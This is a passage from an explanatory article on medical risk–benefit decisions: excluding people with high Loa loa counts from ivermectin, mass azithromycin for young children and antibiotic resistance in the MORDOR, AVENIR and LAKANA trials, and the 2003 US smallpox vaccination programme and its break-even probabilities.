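People who did not get the first dose need another test. Of 134 people excluded for high Loa loa counts in 2015, 53 had fallen below the cut-off by 2017 and could take ivermectin. Two others had been below it in 2015 but missed treatment because of pregnancy or illness. Their counts had since roughly doubled, to about 29,000.

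### The people left out

The test most benefits the people it excludes from treatment, because they would have suffered nearly all the serious harm if everyone had taken the drug. They also benefit when their neighbours are treated, because blackflies then have fewer larvae to spread. But some of them have river blindness, and it would be unfair to leave them untreated just because the standard drug is dangerous for them.

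In Okola, the researchers went back to the excluded people and tested small skin samples for river blindness. They offered five weeks of daily doxycycline to those who were infected. This antibiotic kills the adult river blindness worm but doesn't affect Loa loa. Treating a whole population this way would be impractical, but an area like Okola has only about a hundred such people.

A programme that finds thousands or tens of thousands of larvae in someone's blood arguably has a duty to treat that person for Loa loa too. Doctors used to consider the infection almost harmless. Two studies have linked it to a higher death rate, but they have not established that it is the cause. No international guidelines exist for treating it, and the older drug diethylcarbamazine can also cause encephalopathy in people with many larvae.

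### Drugs that lower the count slowly

Researchers are looking for a drug that reduces Loa loa larvae gradually, so that people with high counts could take it first and ivermectin afterwards, but none is ready yet.

Chesnais, Hemilembolo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and efficacy of 3- and 5-day regimens of levamisole in loiasis*, gave 92 people in the Republic of the Congo either levamisole, a common drug for intestinal worms, or a placebo. No one had a serious reaction. After five daily doses the typical larval count had fallen by about half, but by day 30 it was only 18% below its starting level. Someone with 100,000 larvae per millilitre needs an 80% fall to reach the cut-off, and only two of the 28 people on the five-day course had a fall that large by day 5.

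Albendazole, another drug for intestinal worms, works more slowly. In *Assessment of the efficacy and safety of two albendazole regimens*, a trial in Gabon, 32 people with at least 8,000 larvae per millilitre took it daily for 30 days, and the count fell below that level in over 70% of them. Village health workers would struggle to supervise a month of daily pills. Boullé and colleagues also mention two recent cases of encephalopathy after albendazole, one fatal.

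Moxidectin is related to ivermectin but suppresses river blindness larvae for longer. *Safety and Short-term Efficacy of a Single Dose of 2 mg Moxidectin* (Wafeu, Lepage and colleagues, 2024) compared a low dose of moxidectin with ivermectin in people with few Loa loa larvae. According to *Activity of antifilarial drugs on microfilaremia in the treatment of loiasis*, larva counts fell more slowly with moxidectin and there were no serious reactions. But people with so few larvae can safely take ivermectin, so the trial doesn't show whether moxidectin is safe for people who can't.

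CRTV's *Cameroon Launches « Moxidectin » to Fight River Blindness* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Cameroon launched a project to use moxidectin in the districts of Bafia and Ntui, where river blindness has persisted. Until a trial includes people with high Loa loa counts, programmes that use moxidectin where the worm is common will still need to find those people before giving the drug.

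## Azithromycin for young children where child mortality is high

Health workers in Cameroon made mass ivermectin treatment much safer by leaving out 2% of people, and lost almost none of the benefit. The antibiotic azithromycin lowers child mortality in parts of Africa but also breeds resistant bacteria. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to limit this harm in a similar way, by advising countries to consider the drug only for babies, who are the most likely to die. Two large trials have since tested treating only babies, and neither found a clear benefit.

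### Treating every child twice a year

The original proposal is to visit every household in an area every six months and give each child aged 1 to 59 months a single dose of azithromycin, whether or not the child is ill. Nearly all of these children would survive the next six months without it.

The idea came from campaigns against trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. In 2009 researchers in Ethiopia reported that the odds of a child dying were about half as high in communities treated for trachoma as in untreated ones. Trachoma is not fatal, so the drug was presumably preventing deaths from other causes. Azithromycin works against many bacteria that cause pneumonia and diarrhoea and gives short-term protection against malaria (WHO, 2020), but nobody has established exactly how it saves lives.

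*Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) reported a much larger trial called MORDOR. The researchers randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania to azithromycin or placebo. They randomised communities instead of individual children because treating one child might protect others nearby. Census workers went door to door every six months for two years to record which children had died.

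Mortality was 13.5% lower in the communities given azithromycin (confidence interval 6.7% to 19.8%). The last column of the table shows how many child-years of treatment (one child treated for one year) would prevent one death if the reduction were 13.5% in all three countries.

| Country | Deaths per 1,000 child-years, placebo | Reduction with azithromycin | Child-years per death averted, at 13.5% |
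|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 27.5 | 18.1% (10.0% to 25.5%) | 270 |
| Malawi | 9.6 | 5.7% (−9.7% to 18.9%) | 770 |
| Tanzania | 5.5 | 3.4% (−21.2% to 23.0%) | 1,350 |

Only Niger had a clear reduction in deaths when each country was considered separately. The differences between the countries' percentage reductions could be due to chance, but even if the drug works equally well everywhere, it takes five times as much treatment to save a child in Tanzania as in Niger.

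Azithromycin seemed to harm few children directly. Apart from deaths, researchers recorded 11 hospital admissions or life-threatening illnesses with azithromycin and 9 with placebo. They relied on parents to report problems and could not check children's heart rhythms, which azithromycin can disturb. But MORDOR counted deaths from any cause, so the 13.5% already accounts for any fatal side effects during the trial. Babies under one month did not get the drug, partly because it may cause a blockage of the stomach outlet at that age.

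### Why WHO chose infants

WHO recommended against using azithromycin in this way across all poorer countries. It said countries in sub-Saharan Africa could consider it for infants aged 1 to 11 months where more than 60 of every 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, or more than 80 of every 1,000 children die before their fifth. They would have to monitor deaths, side effects and resistance, and strengthen other measures, such as giving seasonal malaria drugs.

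The age limit was a compromise between preventing deaths and limiting antibiotic resistance. Infants have the highest death rate, and in MORDOR the largest reduction in deaths, 24.9%, was in babies aged 1 to 5 months. Treating only infants would also require far fewer doses, which would presumably lead to less resistance.

This reasoning had two weaknesses. Chance could easily have produced the differences between age groups in MORDOR. The babies who did so well also lived in communities where older children had taken azithromycin, so the trial could not show what would happen if only babies were treated.

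### Tests in Niger and Mali

In the AVENIR trial in Niger, published in 2024 as *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality*, O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues randomly assigned 3,000 rural communities to azithromycin for all children aged 1 to 59 months, azithromycin for infants and placebo for older children, or placebo for all. As deaths accumulated, they assigned new communities more often to whichever treatment was doing best. By the end, more than half of new communities were getting azithromycin for all young children.

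Treating all the children lowered mortality from 13.9 to 11.9 deaths per 1,000 child-years, a reduction of 14% (confidence interval 7% to 22%). When only infants took the drug, their death rate was 22.3 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 on placebo. This 6% reduction has a confidence interval that runs from a 19% reduction to an 8% increase.

A reduction of 2 deaths per 1,000 child-years means that 500 child-years of treatment, or 1,000 doses, prevent one death. Given the confidence interval, the true number could be from about 650 to 2,000 doses. A child who takes azithromycin from the age of one month to the fifth birthday has about a 1% chance of being saved by it. WHO's guideline put the cost at $0.37 to $0.74 a dose, so preventing a death would cost roughly $370 to $740. That is a tiny fraction of what the British health service would pay for Paxlovid to prevent one hospital admission.

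The LAKANA trial in Mali treated only infants. *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival* (Haidara, Adubra and colleagues, 2025) compared placebo with two or four doses of azithromycin a year in 1,151 villages. There were 11.9 deaths per 1,000 child-years on placebo, 11.8 with two doses and 11.3 with four. The death rate was 1.00 times the placebo rate with two doses (0.83 to 1.19) and 0.93 times with four (0.75 to 1.15).

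LAKANA is a weaker test of WHO's advice than it looks, because far fewer babies died than the researchers expected. They estimate that about 36 of every 1,000 babies in the placebo villages died before their first birthday, well below WHO's threshold of 60 for considering treatment. Mortality may have fallen across Mali, or the researchers' visits every three months may have changed how families looked after their babies. Infants in AVENIR died at twice the rate of those in LAKANA, so AVENIR is the better guide to places where WHO would consider treatment.

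### Why treating only infants did so little

Most of the children who die are over one. *Azithromycin for childhood mortality*, a set of slides by the AVENIR investigator Lietman, gives the number of deaths in each age group. In the placebo communities, infants accounted for 16% of the child-years and 524 of the 1,923 deaths, or 27%. Children aged 12 to 59 months were half as likely to die in a given year, but there were five times as many of them. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose similarly observed that most cases of heart disease occur among the many people at ordinary risk.

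The table applies AVENIR's death rates to 100,000 children with the same mix of ages, followed for a year.

| Who takes azithromycin | Doses | Deaths at 1–11 months | Deaths at 12–59 months | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 382 | 1,011 | 1,393 |
| Infants only | 32,000 | 357 | 1,021 | 1,378 |
| All children | 200,000 | 296 | 896 | 1,192 |

Even if azithromycin had cut deaths among infants by 14%, treating only them would have prevented about 53 deaths, compared with 201 when everyone was treated. The older children die at a rate of about 12 per 1,000 a year, which is probably above the break-even risk for a drug with so few direct side effects.

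But the children's ages cannot explain why the infants benefited so little. In the table, 61 fewer infants die when older children are treated too, although the infants take the same drug at the same dose either way. Their death rate was 17% lower (4% to 28%) when all children were treated, at 18.5 per 1,000 compared with 22.3 when only infants were treated.

The most likely explanation is that older children pass infections to babies. If only the baby in a household takes azithromycin, the baby may soon be infected again. Treating everyone at once could reduce the number of infections going around. Haidara and colleagues add that older children are more likely than breast-fed babies to carry certain harmful gut bacteria.

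A trial in Burkina Faso fits this explanation. Researchers gave a single dose of azithromycin or placebo to 32,877 babies at routine clinic visits and treated no one else. By six months of age, 82 babies on azithromycin and 75 on placebo had died, according to CIDRAP's *Trial finds azithromycin at well-child visits doesn't reduce death*. But babies whose parents bring them to a clinic may be healthier than average, and only about one in 200 died, so they had less to gain from the drug.

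Arzika, Amza and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the AVENIR data. If siblings are the source of infection, treating older children should mainly help babies who live with one. Among these babies, the death rate was 22% lower when all children were treated than when only infants were (7% to 35% lower). Among babies with no older child at home, it was 9% lower (27% lower to 15% higher). The difference between the two groups is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Babies also catch infections from neighbours' children, which would make the groups more alike.

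Chance could also have hidden a real benefit from treating infants alone. A simple pooling of the AVENIR and LAKANA results for two doses a year gives a 4% reduction in mortality, with a confidence interval from a 14% reduction to an 8% increase. The interval only just includes an effect as large as the one from treating all children. For infants as a whole, it excludes a reduction close to the 25% in the youngest babies that had persuaded WHO.

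Counts of deaths by age are enough to show that treating only infants would lose most of the benefit. The evidence that treating older children also protects babies is good but not conclusive, because it depends mainly on one comparison in one country. No trial has shown that azithromycin gives babies no benefit when only they are treated.

By contrast, *The Effect of Widespread Distribution of Azithromycin on Childhood Mortality*, a review that combined 27 trials, found a benefit only in infants, whose mortality was 22% lower with mass treatment. But the results behind that figure varied so much that the average means little, and AVENIR is much better evidence because it compared the two approaches directly.

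### Resistance harms people who never took the drug

Unlike isoniazid and aspirin, which injure the people who take them, azithromycin could do its main harm to anyone. A dose kills the susceptible bacteria in a child's gut and throat, and the resistant ones survive and multiply. The child passes some of them on to parents, siblings and neighbours. If one of these people later develops pneumonia or a blood infection from resistant bacteria, the antibiotic that should have cured it may fail. A family that refuses azithromycin is still exposed to the resistance that comes from treating other children.

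This harm does not fit easily into the usual formula because it has no fixed rate per person treated. It depends on how many doses a whole region uses, how far resistant bacteria spread and how long they last. It may also appear years after the benefit.

A trial that counts deaths will detect only some of the harm from antibiotic resistance. Deaths from resistant infections lower the measured benefit of azithromycin if they occur among young children in the treated communities within two years, but not if they occur among adults, in other districts or in later years. Resistant bacteria can also spread to the placebo communities, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

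At AVENIR's death rates, resistance would cancel the benefit if it eventually killed one person for every 1,000 doses. If it killed one for every 2,000 doses, or one per 1,000 child-years at two doses a year, a 14% reduction in mortality would only offset the harm where the death rate without treatment was at least 1 ÷ 0.14, or about 7 per 1,000 child-years. Treatment would then be worthwhile in the AVENIR communities, where the rate was 13.9, but not in MORDOR's Tanzanian ones, where it was 5.5. Nobody knows how many deaths resistance would actually cause, and the number could be far lower.

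### What the trials found about resistance

All three trials included smaller studies of resistance to macrolides, the family of antibiotics that includes azithromycin. The most worrying results come from MORDOR. *Temporal Trends in Phenotypic Macrolide and Nonmacrolide Resistance for Streptococcus pneumoniae* reports that after two years, macrolide resistance in pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, was four times as high in Niger's azithromycin villages as in its placebo villages.

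*Selection of Macrolide and Non-Macrolide Resistance with Mass Azithromycin Distribution* reports that after four years, genes for macrolide resistance were 7.5 times as common in the children's guts (4.0 to 21.7). Genes for resistance to other antibiotics, including beta-lactams, the group that contains penicillin, had also increased. Doctors depend on beta-lactams to treat many of the same infections as macrolides.

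Resistance seems to have risen less in AVENIR. For *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* (2026), Doan, Yan and colleagues swabbed about 30 children in each of 150 villages, six months after the fourth round of treatment. Macrolide resistance genes in the gut were 1.16 times as common where all children had taken azithromycin as where none had (1.06 to 1.28), and 1.04 times as common where only infants had (0.94 to 1.15). They detected no increase in resistance to other antibiotics.

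The 16% increase is less reassuring than it sounds. Doan and colleagues think it was small because resistance was already high in the placebo villages, presumably from other antibiotic use and perhaps from bacteria that spread from treated villages. One resistance gene was seven times as common in the guts of children from the fully treated villages. In the nose and throat, macrolide resistance genes were about twice as common with either approach, but the confidence intervals ran from a slight decrease to nearly a fivefold increase. The researchers measured genes instead of testing whether live bacteria survived the drug, so the effect on patients is unclear.

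LAKANA's researchers did test live bacteria. They decided beforehand to accept an increase in macrolide resistance if its whole confidence interval lay below 10 percentage points (Juma, Luoma and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration*). The table shows the results in children aged 4 to 14 months, about a year after the last round of treatment.

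| Bacteria and yearly doses | Resistant, placebo | Resistant, azithromycin | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcus, two doses | 13.4% | 14.5% | 1.0 (−4.7 to 6.8) |
| Pneumococcus, four doses | 13.4% | 17.2% | 3.8 (−3.3 to 10.9) |
| *E. coli*, two doses | 5.1% | 6.4% | 1.3 (−2.4 to 4.9) |
| *E. coli*, four doses | 5.1% | 9.1% | 4.0 (−0.7 to 8.7) |

Two doses a year met the standard for both kinds of bacteria. Four doses did not, because the interval for pneumococcus extends to 10.9 points. Three months after the last round, Juma and colleagues also tested four-year-olds who had never been eligible for the drug. These children's results come closest to measuring the harm to other people. With two doses a year, resistance in this group was slightly lower than in the placebo villages, by 2.8 points for pneumococcus (from 10.1 lower to 4.4 higher) and 1.4 for *E. coli*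 (from 4.4 lower to 1.7 higher).

A margin of 10 points is wide, though. Juma and colleagues borrowed it from other kinds of trial because there was no agreed margin for resistance. If only 5% of *E. coli* are resistant at the start, an increase of just under 10 points would nearly triple resistance and still fall within the margin. Most of the children in the table were born too late to have received a dose, so the figures show how much resistance remained in the villages after treatment. It may have been higher during treatment.

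More importantly, LAKANA treated only infants, which has not been shown to save lives. Treating all children under five does save lives, but it takes about six times as many doses, so LAKANA's fairly reassuring results may not apply to it. When all children under five were treated, AVENIR found a small increase in resistance in the gut and an unclear result in the nose and throat, while MORDOR found large increases.

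### Whether to treat all children under five

O'Brien and Lietman think the results justify treating all children aged 1 to 59 months. In CIDRAP's *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5*, Lietman says resistance may level off because children leave the programme when they turn five and the babies who replace them have never taken the drug. Doan and colleagues describe a study of 150 MORDOR communities that gives this some support. Macrolide resistance in the gut was not significantly higher after five years of treatment than after two or three, although no communities stayed on placebo for the full five years. Azithromycin also showed no sign of losing its effect during MORDOR, where the reduction in deaths grew from 7% in the first six months to 22% in the last six.

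The best argument for widening treatment is that the deaths it would prevent are already happening, in places where a sick child often cannot get an antibiotic. WHO's panel made a similar argument in 2020, describing deaths from future resistance as hypothetical. It thought that people in these communities would care far more about their children's survival. Lietman said that the treatment "wouldn't be forever" and sees it as a stopgap until health care improves.

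One argument for restraint is that the people the programme may harm have no say in it. Someone in another district, or a child born in ten years' time, gains nothing from today's doses and may need an antibiotic that no longer works. Another argument is that two-year trials measure the benefit well and the harm badly. By the time countries have proof that resistance is killing people, it may be irreversible.

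The benefit is also likely to shrink. Preventing one death in Niger took about 400 doses in MORDOR and 1,000 in AVENIR. AVENIR covered some districts with lower mortality, but seasonal malaria drugs had also become routine by then, and child deaths in the region were falling. As with aspirin and Paxlovid, other improvements reduce the number of deaths the drug can prevent, while each dose still encourages resistance. A programme that is justified in Niger today could stop being so within ten years, and health ministries may find it hard to end a popular treatment.

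Current evidence seems to justify treating all young children where the death rate is close to AVENIR's, provided the country keeps measuring deaths and resistance and decides in advance when to stop. The case is much weaker where the rate is closer to Tanzania's. The case for treating only infants is also weak, because it still involves using the antibiotic on a large scale and may save very few children.

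Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali have already gone beyond WHO's advice. They now run large programmes for all children aged 1 to 59 months, according to Doan and colleagues. Nigeria's has reached 15.76 million children, as Babalola (2026) reports in *15.7m children reached across Northern States under SARMAAN*. Researchers in Niger are using the national programme as another trial, AVENIR II, in which a tenth of clinic areas start treatment later. They will also take samples from children who come to health posts with chest or gut infections, which should show more clearly whether resistance is making people ill.

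WHO's 2020 guideline was meant to last two or three years. WHO (2026) announced in April that a panel would meet from 30 June to 2 July to update it. The panel was to consider how the drug's effect varies with age and baseline mortality, as well as the long-term risk of resistance. WHO has not yet published new recommendations, so it still advises considering azithromycin only for infants.

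## Smallpox vaccination in 2003 against an outbreak that might never come

Niger's health ministry knows roughly how many deaths azithromycin could prevent because census workers can count how many young children die, but the Americans who planned smallpox vaccination in 2002 had no such figure. The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the United States had stopped vaccinating the public in 1972. In December 2002, fearing that someone might release the virus, the government announced that it would vaccinate health workers again. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, calls this a decision "to vaccinate people against a disease that does not exist".

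Doctors knew the vaccine worked, which they had not known about hydroxychloroquine. It protects at least 95% of people who receive it before exposure, and smallpox killed up to 30% of unvaccinated patients. But nobody knew how likely an outbreak was.

### How dangerous the old vaccine was

The vaccine contains live vaccinia, a relative of the smallpox virus. Vaccinia usually causes a single sore where the needle pricked the skin, but in a few people it spreads further or the brain becomes inflamed. The best figures on how often this happens come from two surveys of vaccinations in 1968, which CDC compares in *Smallpox Vaccine*.

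| Per million first vaccinations | National survey | Ten-state survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation of the brain | 2.9 | 12.3 |
| Progressive vaccinia (the sore keeps spreading and destroys tissue) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Eczema vaccinatum (the virus spreads over skin affected by eczema) | 10.4 | 38.5 |
| All life-threatening reactions | 14.2 | 52.3 |
| Deaths | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The national survey found most of its cases through requests for an antibody treatment. That treatment does not help against inflammation of the brain, so the survey missed many patients who had it. In the ten states, researchers asked doctors directly. The death rates are close, but the ten states had only about 650,000 first vaccinations, so their rate of 1.5 per million comes from a single death.

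*Risks of serious complications and death from smallpox vaccination* (2003) combined seven American studies from the 1960s, with about 13 million first vaccinations. Babies under one were nearly three times as likely as older people to develop inflammation of the brain, which killed 29% of those who had it. Almost everyone with progressive vaccinia had a blood cancer or an immune deficiency. The risk of brain inflammation was 26 times lower in people who had been vaccinated before.

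Vaccinated people can also pass vaccinia to others. None of the 169 vaccinated people who developed eczema vaccinatum died, but 3 of the 132 who caught it from a vaccinated person did. Clinics can turn away a volunteer who has eczema, but they may never see a volunteer's child who has it. By 2003 many more Americans had weakened immune systems because of HIV, cancer treatment or transplants, so the old complication rates may have been too low to reflect the current risk.

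### The break-even probability

Vaccinating people in advance saves lives on average only if

probability of an outbreak × deaths that advance vaccination would avert in it > deaths from the vaccine

The break-even probability is therefore the number of deaths from the vaccine divided by the number that advance vaccination would avert if an outbreak came. It is another form of the break-even risk, because each person's baseline risk is the chance of an outbreak multiplied by the chance of falling ill in one. The probability must cover all the years the vaccine protects. A chance of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years.

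Suppose the vaccine kills one person per million vaccinated, and the government can vaccinate either 10 million health workers or 200 million members of the public. The table's figures for deaths averted are invented.

| Group | Deaths from the vaccine | Averted in a moderate outbreak | Break-even probability | Averted in a very large outbreak | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 10 | 50 | 20% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
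| Public | 200 | 100 | None | 10,000 | 2% |

In the moderate outbreak, vaccinating the public in advance would kill more people than it could save, even if the outbreak were certain to happen. If the very large outbreak has a 1% chance of happening, vaccinating health workers prevents 50 deaths on average and causes 10, while vaccinating the public prevents 100 and causes 200. Health workers benefit more per person because they would meet patients before anyone had recognised the disease. Most of the public would never be near a case, or could get the vaccine after the outbreak started.

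Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, used data from European and North American outbreaks since the Second World War to calculate how likely an outbreak had to be for vaccination to save more lives than it took. They estimated that vaccinating health workers across the country would cause 25 deaths, and that vaccinating the public as well would bring the total to 482. For health workers, the break-even probability of a moderate outbreak was 0.22. About 300 people would die in such an outbreak if doctors isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. For a very large outbreak, with about 55,000 deaths, the break-even probability was 0.002.

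Dividing 25 by these probabilities suggests that vaccinating health workers would avert about 114 deaths in the moderate outbreak and 12,500 in the very large one. Bozzette and colleagues concluded that an outbreak would have to be much more likely to justify vaccinating the public. By their figures, vaccinating the public as well would cause another 457 deaths, more than would remain to be prevented in the moderate outbreak. In the very large one, even if it prevented all of the remaining 42,000 or so deaths, the break-even probability would be about 1%, five times the figure for health workers.

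### Whether one person should accept the vaccine

In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), Martin Meltzer, an economist at CDC, weighed the decision for a single volunteer. He multiplied the chance of an outbreak by the chance of being exposed in it, the chance of catching the disease if exposed, and the vaccine's effectiveness of 98%. In his analysis, people should accept the vaccine if the result is larger than their risk of a serious reaction, which he put at 1 in 100,000.

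If 1,000 people caught smallpox before anyone noticed the outbreak, an average American would have a 1 in 280,000 chance of being one of them. This is smaller than the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine, so the average American should refuse vaccination even if the outbreak were certain. A health worker with a 1 in 100 chance of meeting an infectious patient, and a 70% chance of then catching the disease, should accept vaccination if the probability of the outbreak is above about 1 in 700, which Meltzer rounds to 1 in 1,000. For a member of a team that would investigate suspected cases, the threshold is 1 in 16,000.

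The chance of contact with a patient matters almost as much as the chance of an outbreak, and for most health workers it would be less than 1 in 100. Meltzer estimated that about 100 patients might go to hospital early on if all 1,000 cases were in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where some 65,000 people work in emergency rooms. If each patient exposed one worker, each worker's chance of contact would be about 1 in 650. Under the same formula, these workers should accept vaccination only if the chance of such an outbreak in their region is about 1% or more. If each patient exposed ten workers, the threshold would be 0.1%.

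In the main results, Meltzer treats a serious reaction as equal to a case of smallpox, which probably overstates the vaccine's relative harm. On the death rates that Meltzer used, about one in ten serious reactions is fatal, compared with up to three in ten cases of smallpox, so counting a case of smallpox as three times as bad as a serious reaction seems fairer. Meltzer also tried counting it as 35 times as bad, in which case an average American should accept the vaccine if the chance of the 1,000-case outbreak is about 8%, or about 0.1% if the outbreak would reach 100,000 cases before anyone noticed it.

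Bozzette and Meltzer agree that the people most likely to meet the first patients should be vaccinated first. Their thresholds are hard to compare because Bozzette's group counted deaths in the whole country, while Meltzer counted one person's illnesses until the outbreak was discovered. A nurse who stays healthy can keep treating patients and will not infect a ward, but Meltzer's formula leaves out both benefits. A nurse considering only personal risk may therefore reasonably refuse a vaccine that a government reasonably offers.

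### The value of waiting

Smallpox vaccine still works soon after exposure, whereas aspirin taken after a heart attack cannot undo the damage. Meltzer cites a study in which about 2% of people vaccinated within seven days of exposure fell ill, compared with 79% of people who had never had the vaccine. Protection fades quickly with delay. In another study, 75% of those vaccinated within ten days fell ill, compared with 96% of the unvaccinated. CDC's plan aimed to reach people within three or four days.

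Waiting therefore keeps much of the benefit and avoids all the harm if no outbreak comes. How much benefit it keeps depends on how quickly health workers could find and vaccinate people. Kaplan, Craft and Wein (2002), in *Emergency response to a smallpox attack*, modelled an outbreak starting with 1,000 infected people in a city of 10 million. They compared vaccinating the whole city immediately with the CDC's plan at the time, which was to vaccinate each patient's contacts and widen the programme only if that failed.

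Kaplan's lecture *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)* uses the results to find the break-even probability for vaccinating the city in advance. It assumes that vaccinating in advance would cause 10 deaths and prevent all deaths from a later outbreak. The last column of the table follows from the same figures.

| Response once the outbreak starts | Deaths in the outbreak | Break-even probability for vaccinating in advance | Expected deaths from waiting, at a 1% chance of an outbreak |
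|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone at once | 560 | 1.8% | 6 |
| Vaccinate contacts, then everyone if that fails | 4,680 | 0.2% | 47 |
| Vaccinate contacts only | 110,000 | 0.009% | 1,100 |

At a 1% chance of an outbreak, a city that can vaccinate everyone quickly should wait, because vaccinating in advance would cause 10 deaths, but a city that can only trace contacts should vaccinate in advance. The break-even probability differs 200-fold between the two cities, although the vaccine and the disease are the same. Stockpiling doses and training vaccinators can therefore make advance vaccination unnecessary without injuring anyone.

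Kaplan and colleagues wanted mass vaccination as soon as an outbreak began in a large city. In their model, contact tracing fails because health workers have to find each patient's contacts within a few days while the queue of contacts grows. The pace of mass vaccination doesn't depend on the number of new cases. Once an outbreak has begun, its probability no longer has to be estimated, and a vaccine that kills one person per million is far safer than an uncontrolled epidemic.

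Tracing may work better than they assumed. According to CIDRAP News' *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack* (2002), Meltzer called the mathematics sound but objected to two assumptions. In the model, patients infected others only in the three days before the rash, whereas historically more than 80% of infections came later, when a patient is easier to recognise. They also assumed investigators would find only the half of contacts whom patients could name. Another group modelled a community of 2,000 people and found only twice as many deaths with tracing as with mass vaccination. Kaplan replied that the gap grows with the size of the city.

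Kaplan's better argument is that one possible mistake is far deadlier than the other. Vaccinating a whole city when tracing would have been enough causes about 10 deaths. Relying on tracing when it is going to fail causes more than 100,000 in the model, so mass vaccination is the better choice if there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that tracing will fail. The lecture goes further and concludes that if a major outbreak is possible at all, its probability hardly matters. This is nearly true when choosing a response once people are falling ill, but the probability does matter when deciding whether to vaccinate in advance. Kaplan's own thresholds for that decision range from 0.009% to 1.8%.

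Waiting to vaccinate until an outbreak begins also depends on someone recognising the first cases. In *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols*, a recent Korean modelling study, early recognition and fast vaccination did most to limit an outbreak, and mass vaccination became essential when recognition came late.

### What happened in 2003

In June 2002 CDC's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people, mostly investigators and the staff of designated hospitals. Margaret Rennels, one of the advisers, told Seppa (*Vaccine for All?*) that officials had asked the panel to assume a low risk of an outbreak, and that it might have decided differently if told that one was coming. In October the panel raised the number to 500,000, because patients would go to the nearest emergency room instead of a designated hospital. Its chairman said the figure was a rough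 calculation, based on about 100 people at each of some 5,100 hospitals.

The president's plan started with the same 500,000, then extended the offer to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally to members of the public who insisted on having the vaccine. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 civilians had been vaccinated, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*.

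Some volunteers soon developed inflammation of the heart or its lining, a harm that the 1968 surveys had missed. *Myocarditis, pericarditis, and dilated cardiomyopathy after smallpox vaccination among civilians* (2008) reports 21 cases among 37,901 people, or 5.5 per 10,000. Doctors in Europe and Australia had seen this after smallpox vaccination, but nobody had linked it to the American vaccine. *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization* reports that most cases were mild and none was fatal, though 43% of the patients went to hospital.

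The measured rate of myocarditis or pericarditis after vaccination depends heavily on how hard researchers looked. Among service members having their first smallpox vaccination in 2002–03, doctors diagnosed 1.6 cases per 10,000, about 7.5 times the normal rate, according to *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis*. A later study of healthy adults given ACAM2000, a newer live vaccine, found a rate of 57 per 10,000 (19 to 133).

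Even the civilian figure is 55 times the rate of serious reactions that Meltzer assumed. Even if a case of heart inflammation is only a fiftieth as bad as a case of smallpox, counting these cases doubles the expected harm of the vaccine and therefore the break-even probability.

Heart attacks caused more alarm, but the vaccine may not have caused them. By late March 2003 doctors had reported seven among vaccinated civilians and service members, three of them fatal. Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues (2004), in *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947*, checked death certificates from the last time an American city had vaccinated on a huge scale. More than 6 million New Yorkers received the vaccine during the 1947 outbreak, and the researchers found no increase in deaths from heart disease. Many of those New Yorkers had presumably been vaccinated before, so the comparison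 is imperfect.

Vaccinations fell steeply in April and May 2003, after the reports of heart problems and the end of major combat in Iraq. In May the Institute of Medicine called for a pause, and in June CDC's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating no one beyond the first group of health workers. CDC said it would continue, but few volunteers were left. In August the institute's panel also opposed offering the vaccine to the public. HealthDay's *Panel* (2003) reports that the panel's chairman, Brian Strom, said offering it indiscriminately did not meet the standards of medical ethics.

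CDC had asked the institute for advice on running the programme, so the final review did not judge whether the policy was right. It did criticise the government for never explaining why it had chosen those numbers of people, or why the matter was urgent even though officials kept saying they knew of no imminent threat. In September 2003 American inspectors reported finding no evidence of smallpox in Iraq, yet the government neither updated its assessment of the threat nor restated it.

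The programme also disrupted other public health work, which none of the models included. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies said that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some cancelled family planning clinics or delayed childhood vaccinations. Delaying measles vaccination, for example, leaves children unprotected against a disease that still occurs.

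### Deciding without a defensible probability

The chairman of CDC's advisers said that they had been told the risk was "low but not zero" and could not put a number on it. They could still make a decision without one, because they only had to judge whether the probability of an outbreak was above or below the break-even point. For a member of an investigation team, the break-even point in Meltzer's model was 1 in 16,000, and few people in 2002 would have been confident that the probability was lower. For the average American, even a certain outbreak of 1,000 cases would not have justified vaccination. The hard decision was whether to vaccinate ordinary hospital staff, for whom the break-even points ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5.

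At the civilian rates, vaccinating the original 20,000 people would cause about 11 cases of heart inflammation and probably no deaths, while vaccinating 10 million would cause about 5,500 cases and 10 deaths. Defending the larger plan therefore required an argument about how likely an outbreak was, though a vague fear of one made the smaller plan easy to defend.

People who can't choose between several probabilities can average them, since the expected benefit rises in proportion to the probability. Someone who thinks that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible should act as if the chance were about 1 in 200. The average depends almost entirely on the higher figure, so whoever gives that figure has the most influence over the result, which is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind it. The volunteers in 2003 never saw such evidence, and one doctor complained that it was not enough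 for an official to say "I'm worried about this; trust me".

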